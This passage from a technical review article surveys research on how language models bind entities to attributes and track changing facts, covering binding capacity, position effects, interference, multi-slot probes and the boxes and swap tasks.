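Dai and colleagues list several limits of their work, including that their texts are synthetic even after the rewriting. They also fitted a projection to Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with marked relations, and it recovered the indices better in documents that resembled those it was fitted to. It is therefore uncertain how well the method, which they also propose for monitoring a model's bindings, would work on unfamiliar text.

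They don't explain how a model computes the indices. They found a small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, whose removal hurt accuracy much more than removing random heads. But these heads act at the last token, after the indices are already in the context. We don't know how a model decides which people in a story need an index, or what happens when someone who first appears as an attribute, such as Ann's boss, later has a home and a job of his own.

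They also don't compare the grid with other mechanisms. In the three-item groups that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, the words in the question can guide retrieval. If "Oslo" carried copies of "Ann" and "lives", those two words would identify its cell just as well as two numbers would. The size of the grid could also matter, because all of these texts have three entities and at most four relations, and the order signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured became unreliable in the middle of much longer lists.

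## Why do errors grow when a context holds many entities?

Many small models recall a single binding almost perfectly but fail often when the text contains eight. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured this decline with prompts that list *K* pairs of an entity and a task and then ask for one entity's task. The model is right if it gives that task the highest logit among 25 possible tasks, so chance is 4%. The paper defines a model's capacity, K₅₀, as the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. For a model that recalls a single pair 96% of the time, K₅₀ is the number of pairs at which recall falls to 50%.

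In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

K₅₀ = c N^0.82

where c is a constant. On this formula, doubling a model's size raises its capacity by about 77%. A coarser measurement on 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters gave a less regular picture. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs all the way from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 went from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 24 at 3 billion, the most the test could measure, and then back to 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 pairs for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. The two groups differ in data, architecture and much else, so this comparison doesn't show what made the newer models better.

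Unrelated text between the list and the question lowers recall further. In eight models, 256 tokens of filler cut the median recall of eight pairs from 54% to 20%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight listed tasks.

These figures describe small open models, and larger ones handle lists of this length well. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B answered 98% of questions correctly with eight pairs and 64 random tokens before the question.

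Even a low error rate can matter when a task depends on several bindings. If a model recalls each of eight bindings 90% of the time, then by Ravulapalli and Chadha's bounds it recalls all eight between 20% and 90% of the time, depending on how often the errors occur together. If the errors are independent, it recalls all eight 43% of the time.

### Entities in the text and entities in the question

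Adding entities usually makes a text longer, so the length alone could cause the errors. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) kept the length constant. Its text changed the value of each of 46 categories, such as "landform" and "tools", 125 or 350 times, and the model had to report the last value for some or all of them. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5% of its answers were right when it had to report all 46. The paper scores each value separately, so this drop doesn't simply reflect the difficulty of getting a long list entirely right.

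Wang and Sun attribute the decline to interference between the categories. But the text contained the same 46 categories each time, and only the number the question asked about changed. In a second version, they removed the categories the question didn't ask about, and accuracy was nearly the same, so the extra categories did little harm as long as the model didn't have to report them. The instructions named the relevant categories before the text began, so the model may have been able to ignore the rest while reading, which a model can't do if it learns only at the end which entity matters.

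The repeated updates also make this task harder than a plain list of bindings, because each category has many outdated values.

### How far "lost in the middle" still holds

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models often miss information in the middle of a long text, which they called the "lost in the middle" effect. They varied the position of the relevant item in a set of documents or a list of key-value pairs. According to the summary in *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), accuracy was highest when the item came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B, which are now several generations old.

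The effect has since become small for simple factual questions. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found no sign of it in Gemini 2.5 Flash, even close to the maximum input length. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents, placing the one with the answer at five different positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

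| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

There were 500 questions in each language. The gap between the best and worst of five scores can't be negative, so chance probably accounts for part of the smallest gaps.

The position of the relevant text still matters when the surrounding text resembles it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem among other such problems with worked solutions. In a context of 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end but only 8% of those placed in the middle. Four newer models did better in the middle, where three of them scored within six points of their accuracy at the end.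 But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four scored between 16 and 56 points lower in the middle than at the end.

A model given many unanswered problems also has to determine which one to solve, and it may tend to choose the last, so this may not be a failure to find information. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, all nine models came within four points of their usual accuracy at that position. They used only 50 problems per condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

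A harder retrieval test, from OpenAI, repeats the same request several times in a long conversation and has the model reproduce the response to one particular occurrence (LLM Stats, *OpenAI-MRCR*). *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, with eight similar requests and up to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6%. In September, the software developer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3% on the eight-item test at 512,000 to a million tokens, and 100% at half that length. The best models can therefore now distinguish eight similar items even in very long contexts. Eight is a small number, though, so this result doesn't show how many bindings such a model can keep apart.

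*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the weakness is built into deep transformers. In its mathematical model, the middle of a text has little influence on the output even before training, and the first 100 training steps deepen this dip. This could explain the origin of the effect, but the small gaps in recent models suggest that the rest of training can remove most of it.

### Which wrong answers models give

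A model's wrong answers often come from items that resemble the right one. In the first five models Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a related mistake in AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. The agents always chose the right tool but sometimes applied it to the wrong thing. For example, they emailed the wrong person called Alex, or moved an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch itself. All the model families in the study made such errors. Some tasks were ambiguous, such as deleting an old document when several fitted the description. In those cases, the agent's mistake was to act without asking, and it may not have confused any bindings.

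Wrong answers can also come from some positions in the context more often than others. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' answers leaned towards recent items and that performance fell as the number of items to remember rose.

These observations suggest three explanations, which predict different errors.

| Explanation | Errors should increase with | Likely wrong answer |
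|---|---|---|
| The position signal blurs | The number of entities, especially in the middle of a list | An attribute from a neighbouring entity |
| Similar items interfere | The number and similarity of competing items | An attribute from a similar entity |
| One token can hold only a few bindings | The number of bindings that share a token | An attribute from another binding on that token |

Accuracy alone can't decide between them, or even show whether the model has lost a binding. Suppose a model retains the right binding with probability *s* and, if it has done so, finds it with probability *a*. Otherwise it guesses, and is right with probability *b*. Ravulapalli and Chadha write its recall as

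recall = b + (1 − b) · s · a

With *b* = 0.04, a recall of 0.52 requires *s* · *a* = 0.5. The model could be retaining half the bindings and finding all of those, or retaining every binding and finding half.

Some of the errors seem to occur when the model finds and uses the binding. Ravulapalli and colleagues trained probes on the last token's activation and applied them to questions that the models had answered wrongly. With eight pairs, the probes identified the right task in about 32% of these cases on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5% by chance. In those cases, the information had reached the last token, but the model still gave a different answer.

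### Does a blurred position signal explain the errors?

The position signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured becomes less precise in the middle of a list, but in an ordinary prompt a name or a pointer can correct it. This may be why gemma-2-2b-it answered nearly all questions about ten groups correctly, even though its position signal was unreliable for most of those groups.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested how well the queried pair's position in the list and the overlap between the vectors for different entities predict ordinary errors in seven models. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Position alone scored between 0.59 and 0.84, and adding overlap raised the score by less than 0.005.

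This favours the position account over interference, but only for predicting when a model fails. The position account also predicts that wrong answers will come from the correct entity's neighbours. They came no more often than chance from neighbours or from the entity whose vector overlapped most with the correct one. Accuracy was highest at the start of the list and did not recover at the end to form a U-shaped curve, perhaps because 256 tokens of filler separated the list from the question.

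The comparison may also have favored position over interference as an explanation. The entities were unrelated nouns, and in eight models, after the researchers removed the effect of position, the average squared cosine between entity vectors was below 0.01. Vectors that are nearly at right angles overlap so little that differences in their overlap can't predict much. A fairer test of interference would include entities that are hard to tell apart, such as two people called Alex.

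### Interference when the model reads the item

Researchers can vary similarity more directly with the *N-back* task, a memory test from psychology. A person or model sees a sequence of letters and must decide whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. When *N* is 2, the last letter in "r, t, k, r" is not a match, because the letter two places earlier is "t". But the "r" three places earlier is a *lure* that may lead to a false match.

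Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, used this task to separate imprecise attention from interference in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At *N* = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters.

Imprecise attention seems to explain few of the cases in which the models failed to report a true match. The most important attention heads missed the target in only 16% of these errors at *N* = 2, 7% at *N* = 3 and 8% at *N* = 4. In most of the remaining errors, either the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right one and later layers lost it.

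For lures, the heads did attend to a neighbour in more than 90% of the errors. This is expected, because they seem to search for the current letter, which on these trials is at the lure. To answer correctly, the models then have to detect that the letter is in the wrong position. A probe on their activations separated lures from true matches almost perfectly at *N* = 2 and 3, but their answers separated them only slightly better than chance. The models had computed the position of the matching letter but made little use of it.

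Gong then changed the models' activations and measured performance with *d'*, the distance between a model's average scores for matches and non-matches, divided by the spread of the scores. Removing half of the letter information from every item except the target improved *d'* in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *N*, with a median gain of 0.60. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads gave a median gain of only 0.05, and removing random directions had almost no effect.

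A formula shows how interference could produce this result. If we remove a fraction α of the competing letters' content, then

d' = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²D + Z)

S is the signal from the target, and β is the bias that the other letters add, which is negative if lures make non-matches look like matches. D is the variance due to the other letters, and Z is the remaining noise. For example, if S = 2, β = −0.5, D = 3 and Z = 1, then d' is 0.75 at first, 1.32 after removing half the competing content, and 2 after removing all of it. In the experiment, removing everything helped slightly less than removing half, which the formula can't explain.

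Gong concludes that models find the right item but misread it. The two interventions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Sharpening attention increases the differences between existing scores, so it helps only if the target already has the highest score, and it makes the error worse if a blurred position signal gives a neighbour the highest score. Removing the other letters should help whether the model misreads the right item or attends to a neighbour, since attention to a neighbour does little harm when the neighbour's letter is hard to read. The missed matches and the probe are better evidence, because they show that the target and its position are available to the model when it errs.

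Xiong and colleagues similarly found that models represent several items in an entangled form and must suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. They also showed that a transformer with only two layers can learn their memory tasks perfectly, so the architecture doesn't impose the limit. Gong confirmed this for N-back, where the performance of small two-layer models with suitable position embeddings did not decline as *N* increased.

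It is less certain that the same interference occurs when models retrieve attributes. The n-back task identifies the target letter only by its position, and letters repeat. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", the names differ, so a model can use them to find the right attribute. Interference should matter most in texts where names or descriptions recur, as they did where agents made errors.

### Two entities on one token

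The third explanation concerns what a single token can carry. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the tokens about Bob must represent Bob, but they could also carry information about Alice. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) studies whether they do, and what the model does with this information.

They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, and a four-sentence description implies the trait without naming it. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activation in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence. They then used a probe to predict, at each full stop, the traits of all the characters introduced so far.

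An ordinary probe would look for "patient" in the same direction at every token. But the model might represent "this character is patient" in one direction and "the previous character was patient" in another. Bogdan and Lindsey's *multi-slot probe* therefore has several classifiers, one for each possible slot, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each classifier gets. For character *e* at token *t*, its prediction is

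p(e, t) = softmax( Σₖ α(e, t, k) · Wₖᵀhₜ )

where hₜ is the activation, Wₖ contains the weights of classifier *k*, and α(e, t, k) is the router's weight for that classifier. Training adjusts the classifiers and routers together, and nobody tells the probe which slot should do what.

With one classifier, the probe predicted 29.7% of the traits in new prompts correctly, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two classifiers and 56.3% with four. Each prompt requires 144 predictions, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the one before. A probe that was right about the current character every time and guessed the rest would score about 27%. If it was also right about the previous character every time, it would score about 46%. These estimates are close to the measured results for one and two classifiers, so most of the gain from the second probably comes from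 predicting the previous character's trait.

The routers confirm this division, with one classifier specializing in the current character and another in the previous one. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. The correlation between the two classifiers' weights was only 0.11, so the slots use largely separate directions. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the current character, high for the previous one, and much lower for those further back, except that the first character's trait remained readable through much of the text. Adding a second slot also greatly improved probes on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

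### What the model uses each slot for

To test whether the model uses this information, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to shorter lists, which give each of six characters a one-word trait. In one list, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny and David is brave, in that order.

For the question "Who came after Alice?", the researchers made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, which changed the answer from Bob to David. They then copied the activations at Bob's and David's tokens from the second list into the first. This changed the information about the previous character at each token but not the name, and it made "David" more likely and "Bob" less likely. Copying had a stronger effect through the keys, which determine where attention goes, than through the values. The model seems to answer by searching for a token whose prior-entity slot contains Alice.

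The model also uses the prior-entity slot to detect when neighbouring characters have opposite traits. At the token "cool", Bogdan and Lindsey added a direction that represents the previous character as uncool and removed the direction for "tall". This made the model more likely to report a conflict. The effect appeared when they changed the input to each layer's MLP, which processes each token separately, but not when they changed the attention keys and values. The model therefore seems to compare the two characters at the second character's own token.

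The results were different for questions about one character. To test "Is anyone tall?", the researchers copied activations from a list in which Alice was tall into one in which she was funny. Copying them at Alice's tokens pushed the answer towards "yes", while copying them at Bob's tokens had almost no effect. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character. A probe could decode Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but the model retrieved it from Alice's tokens.

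This restriction does little harm in an ordinary list, because each character has separate tokens that the model can attend to. The third explanation predicts errors only when several bindings depend on the same token, so it can't easily account for the decline in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, where each new pair had its own tokens.

### When two bindings share a word

Bogdan and Lindsey tried to create this situation with a sentence such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." What Alice prepares isn't given until the word "food", which the model has to connect with both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. They then started the answer for the model, for example with "Alice is the one who prepares", and checked whether it continued with "food" or "drinks".

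Guessing scores 50%, but a score of 75% would not show that a model had understood the sentences, because it might be binding each object only to the nearer person and verb.

| Start of the answer | Right object | Model that keeps only the nearer binding | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob consumes | food | food | 100% |
| Alice consumes | drinks | drinks | 100% |
| Alice prepares | food | guesses | 50% |
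| Bob prepares | drinks | guesses | 50% |

Its average is 75%, although it never has two bindings on one token.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on 400 such questions. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made frequent errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. In every family with more than one model tested, the more capable model did better.

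Two control conditions expressed the same facts differently. Most models scored nearly 100% when each binding had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Accuracy was also much higher than in the original condition when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets the model store one binding at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". The models therefore had no general difficulty with these people, verbs and objects, or with two people sharing an object.

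Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the difficulty comes from storing and retrieving two bindings at one token. Both controls support this, but they also remove the delay between "Alice prepares" and its object. Sentences with this kind of delay are uncommon, and a model might fail to connect the first verb with the later object even if the token could hold both bindings. A further control could keep the delay but require only one binding, as in "Alice prepares, with some help from Bob, food."

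The success of the two best models also has more than one possible explanation. They might store both bindings at "food", or one there and the other at the full stop that follows. They could also get every answer right while storing only the nearer binding. Each person in the example prepares one thing and consumes the other, so a model that stores only that Alice consumes drinks can infer that she prepares food. Testing the models on sentences in which one person might prepare and consume the same thing would rule out this inference.

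The test found these failures in particular models, several of which have stronger successors, and it made them answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning may first restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food.", which gives each binding its own token.

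## Do models update a binding when the facts change, or only when asked?

Facts stated early in a text can change later. If a key is the only thing in a chest and you pick it up, the chest is now empty, even if the text never mentions this. A model could revise its representation of the world after every sentence, so that the answer is ready before anyone asks. Or it could leave the original statements as they are and work out what follows from them when it reads the question.

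### Evidence for a running picture

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, made the best early case that models update bindings as the facts change. They studied BART and T5, which have an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that continues it. One of their datasets, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They trained the models to predict the next instruction. Then they fitted a linear probe to the encoder's vectors for each beaker's opening description, and used it to predict what the beaker contained after the instructions.

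The probe was right about 75.5% of the beakers in T5, but 62.7% of the beakers ended up as they began. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that Kim and Schuster later objected that most of the accuracy came from such trivial cases. The objection is fair, but even if the probe was right about every unchanged beaker, it must also have been right about at least a third of the changed ones. In a second dataset, based on a text adventure game, the probe recovered every fact about the current situation 53.8% of the time, while assuming that nothing had changed would have done so 9.7% of the time.

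Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the decoder uses this information. They wrote two texts with the same opening, but the first beaker is then emptied in the first text and the second beaker in the second text. They took the encoder's output for the first text and replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. If these vectors carry the current state, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions that use either. In T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts.

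So these models changed how they represented a beaker before they generated any text about it. We can't tell whether the encoder stored the result ("empty") or only the event ("someone drained two units"), from which the decoder could work out the result. A more serious limitation is that the encoders of BART and T5 read in both directions, so the vector at a beaker's opening description can include information from later instructions. The other models in this debate read only from left to right, so any update has to be stored after the original statement.

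### Small models that combine changes

Left-to-right models can also learn to track changes as they happen. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) gave models sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and trained them to output the current arrangement after every step. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model.

The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one at a time, but this needs about one layer per step, and the models have far fewer than 100 layers. The researchers found no evidence for it. Some of the models instead seemed to use an *associative scan*, which relies on the fact that we can group rearrangements in any way as long as we keep their order:

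a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

In the first layer, each token combines its own rearrangement with the previous token's. In the second layer, it combines this pair with the preceding pair, covering four steps. After *l* layers it covers 2ˡ steps, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Other models first computed whether the number of two-object swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then narrowed down the rest with a similar scan. Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to roughly the length of those in training and failed abruptly on longer ones.

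These experiments show that a transformer can have the current state available at every step. But the models were trained to output that state at every step, and ordinary text rarely gives the full state after each sentence. The middle layers also seem to hold combined changes rather than a series of complete states. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

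### The boxes task

Most research on this question now uses a task from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, then lists up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. The model must give the final contents of the boxes. For example, Box 0 holds an apple and Box 1 holds a peach. The prompt continues, "Put the watch into Box 1. Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1." Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple.

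A model can often answer without tracking anything, because the contents of many boxes never change and can be copied from the opening description. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, therefore report accuracy separately by the number of operations on the box being asked about.

Kim and Schuster concluded that training on text alone does not bring out this ability. Drożdż and Heilbron disagree, at least for more natural texts. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects, then compared the probabilities that models gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. Pythia-410M matched the human participants, who chose the correct continuation 79.3% of the time, and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia reached 89.6%. Pythia's training data includes some code, so this doesn't settle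 whether text alone would be enough.

The story questions are also easier than questions about what a box contains. They concern where an object ended up, and the last sentence that moves the object usually gives the answer. Working out what a box contains may require several sentences, including ones that cancel others. A model could therefore do well on the stories by finding the right sentence when it reaches the question, without tracking locations as it reads. Drożdż and Heilbron themselves note that tests of a model's output can't identify the method behind it.

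### Looking for the whole world in the activations

Tang and colleagues, whose work on CodeLlama-13B came up earlier, looked directly for a running picture of what each box contains. Their prompts end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained two sets of probes at this last "the", each with one probe for every one of 100 possible objects. They trained the *global* probes to predict which box held the object, or that no box did, and the *local* probes to predict only whether the object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence.

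For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes stayed below 0.3 in every layer (chance is about 0.12). The local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that these models do not keep track of the state of all the boxes, but instead gather the information relevant to one box when the question names it.

The figure of 0.9 makes the local probes look better than they are. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right about 86% of the time. Two other figures in the paper's appendix are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were really in it. At the box's number, two words earlier, those figures were 36% and 9%. So the information builds up sharply at the end of the question,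 though the probes recover only part of it.

The last token is also an odd place to look for a running record of every box, since by then the model needs the contents of only one. Tang and colleagues therefore also trained probes at the box number in each operation, to see whether the model had updated that box by then. These probes found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. This is better evidence against updating along the way, but the researchers ran these probes only on the last layer, where a model is mostly preparing to predict the next word. Information about the box could be easier to read in the middle layers.

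Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model instead replays the operations at the end, one layer after another. If it did, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best in earlier layers, and probes for its final contents in later ones. But probes decoded the earlier contents in about the same layers as the final contents, and less accurately, which suggests that the model processes all the operations in parallel.

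Both models did this task poorly. Given only the text to complete, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of a non-empty box in 13% of cases after one operation on it and 29% after two. Llama-3.1-70B did better, but still scored between 26% and 56%, compared with 91% after one operation when the prompt included two solved examples. The search for earlier contents used only texts that the model answered correctly, but a model that usually solves the task might still track more than these two did.

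### Adding an object and removing one

If a model works out the answer at the end, it must combine the opening description with the later operations. Tang and colleagues traced how it does this for each kind of operation.

An instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1" works largely as another statement that the watch is in Box 1. The heads that retrieve an added object fall into the four groups described for objects in an opening list, and many of the heads that work at the last token are the same in both cases. The heads that first link an object to its box are mostly different, but Tang and colleagues could swap them between the two circuits and keep much of the accuracy. Both circuits also use the same directions to carry the object's place in the order. The model still has trouble combining the opening list with the addition. CodeLlama-13B usually listed either the original objects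 or the added one, and rarely both.

Removing an object is harder to explain, because the model must avoid naming an object that the text links to the box. Tang and colleagues compared the logits for the same objects with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The sentence raised the jar's logit much less than those of most other objects in the text, so the jar's rank fell. Its rank also fell, though not as far, when the question was about a box other than Box 2.

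Probes found a "removed" tag both at the word "jar" and at the box number. To see which one the model uses, the researchers erased each separately. Erasing the tag at "jar" made the model name the jar again, while erasing the one at the box number had no effect. The tag the model uses therefore records that the jar was removed, but not which box it was removed from. This causes no errors in the standard boxes task, because each object appears only once, so an object removed from its box is in no other box.

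Moving an object combines the two operations. The model tags the object as removed and links it to the new box. If the tag applied at full strength to every box, the object would disappear from its new box too, so the new link must be able to outweigh the tag.

### Errors that follow from the removal tag

This explanation predicts errors that the standard task can't reveal. Suppose Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. The text continues with "Remove the pill from Box 0", and the model must then say what is in Box 3. The links in the opening description lead the model to both the jar and the pill. But the removal tags "pill" regardless of box, which lowers its ranking, so the model answers with only the jar.

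Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such cases. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag brought it back.

| Case | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, CodeLlama-13B | Restored, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
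| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in a box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The second case is the clearest test. In the first, the text tells someone to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, and a reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. In the third, the model has to identify which operation came last, and erasing the tag doesn't help with that. Llama-3.1-70B nearly always got the third case right, so the larger model must have some way to let a later operation override the tag. Its 50% repair rate is based on only about three failures.

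The repair shows that the tag causes many of these errors, but it isn't a practical fix. Erasing the tag at "pill" helps when the question is about Box 3, but if the question were about Box 0, the same edit would presumably make the model report a pill that is no longer there. A practical fix would have to tie the tag to the box. The probes found a tag at the box number, but it became harder to read as the text grew longer, and the model did not seem to rely on it.

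### Swapping the contents of two boxes

A swap is a useful test because the two positions predict different things about where the answer comes from. In Oh and Demberg's example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then R and S trade contents. A running picture would record at the swap that R now holds the sock. Oh and Demberg propose that the model instead leaves the original bindings alone and changes which label it looks for when it reads the question. If boxes *i* and *j* trade contents, the rule is

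ρ(*k*) = *j* if *k* = *i*; *i* if *k* = *j*; and *k* otherwise.

The rabbit, the sock and the toy have labels 0, 1 and 2, and the swap exchanges 0 and 1.

| Box in the question | Its original label | Label to look for | Object with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | sock |
| S | 1 | 0 | rabbit |
| T | 2 | 2 | toy |

Several results from Gemma-2-9B support this rule. Patching showed that the model takes the word "sock" from its original place in the text, not from a new copy made at the swap. The researchers also compared patches at the full stop after the swap with patches at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Patching at the full stop mostly affected only the box that the prompt asked about, but it should have changed the answers for all three boxes if the model had already rewritten them there. Patching at the end had a stronger and more consistent effect. The model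 therefore has some information about the swap before the question, but not a finished list of what each box contains.

Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. When they kept 38 of the model's 672 heads and replaced the output of the others with averages, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. With three objects to choose from, 0.34 is about chance. Similar circuits in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B recovered 0.91 and 0.84.

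To find out what one group of these heads does, the researchers copied only its attention pattern from a second prompt, which listed the boxes in a different order so that the correct object came first instead of second. If the heads determine which position in the list the model reads, the model should now favour the first object in the original prompt, the rabbit. The rabbit's logit rose by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt kept the order and changed only the objects, and the logit of its answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The control was easy to pass, since an attention pattern determines where a head reads and doesn't contain the word it finds there. But the rise for the rabbit is strong evidence that these heads direct the model to a position in the list.

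These prompts involve a single swap, apart from some tests that added a distractor. Several relevant swaps would make the rule much harder to apply, because the model would have to work backwards. Suppose R and S trade contents, and then S and T do. To find what is now in T, we follow the last swap from T to S and then the first from S to R, which gives the rabbit. Applying the swaps in the order of the text leads only from T to S, which wrongly gives the sock. A model that applies every change in parallel at the end has no obvious way to keep the swaps in order, although an associative scan over them would do it. Nobody has yet shown which of these methods a language model uses for a longer series of swaps in ordinary language.

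### When a value changes many times

Language models are very prone to what psychologists call *proactive interference*, in which older information gets in the way of newer information. If a model overwrote outdated facts, the number of times a fact had changed shouldn't matter much.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used Wang and Sun's lists of 46 repeatedly updated categories and asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in each category. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values per category, and it fell to 25% with 300. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest ones over the whole range.

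When models got the latest value wrong, they gave an older value from the same category 56% of the time, and most of the other errors were failures to give any value. A model that had replaced each old value with the new one could not have given those older values or recalled the first value after 49 changes.

Two other findings of Wang and Sun also fit the view that models choose among the original statements. First, telling the models that earlier values were outdated, or to forget them, barely helped. Second, accuracy depended on how the updates were arranged. It stayed near perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed when each category's updates came in one block, but fell gradually from the start when the categories were mixed. The arrangement would not affect accuracy if models simply kept a record of the latest value.

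*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the problem to the architecture, in which attention is computed over every earlier token and nothing selectively inhibits outdated ones. This is slightly overstated, because attention can give a token almost no weight, and the removal tag in the boxes task is a learned form of suppression. The difficulty is learning which tokens to suppress.

It is less clear why a model returns one old value rather than another. Wang and Sun found that with few updates, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one, as we would expect if the model tracks order slightly imprecisely. Chattaraj and Raj found that with three values per category, the wrong answer was usually the first value, which suggests a bias towards the beginning.

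Unlike the boxes task, these tests state the answer outright in the last update, so the model only has to find the right statement. They give good evidence that old bindings survive and compete, but little evidence about how a model combines changes. The texts also get longer with every update, up to 13,800 pairs, so length may account for part of the decline.

### Does written reasoning change the picture?

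A model that reasons in writing can record the current state as it goes. After each operation it can write "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch", and the final question then requires only an ordinary lookup. This also gets around the limit on layers, because every new sentence gives the model another full pass through the network. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that written steps also help by dividing the task into shorter stretches, so the removal tags have less time to fade.

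But each written step adds another statement that will soon be out of date. After ten operations, the text may contain ten different lists for Box 1, and the model must pick the last. Models have the same problem when a value changes many times.

Chattaraj and Raj's results suggest that reasoning doesn't automatically solve the problem. They summarized accuracy across all update counts in a score with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the joint highest score for first values, 186.4, but scored only 22.0 for latest values, which placed it 35th of 39. Claude 4.5 Opus, which they did not class as a reasoning model, scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest values, so the weakness is not inevitable in current architectures. The study scored only final answers, so we don't know whether o1 tried to keep track of the values as it reasoned or lost them when it wrote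 out all 46. Both models are well behind the current generation.

### What would settle the question

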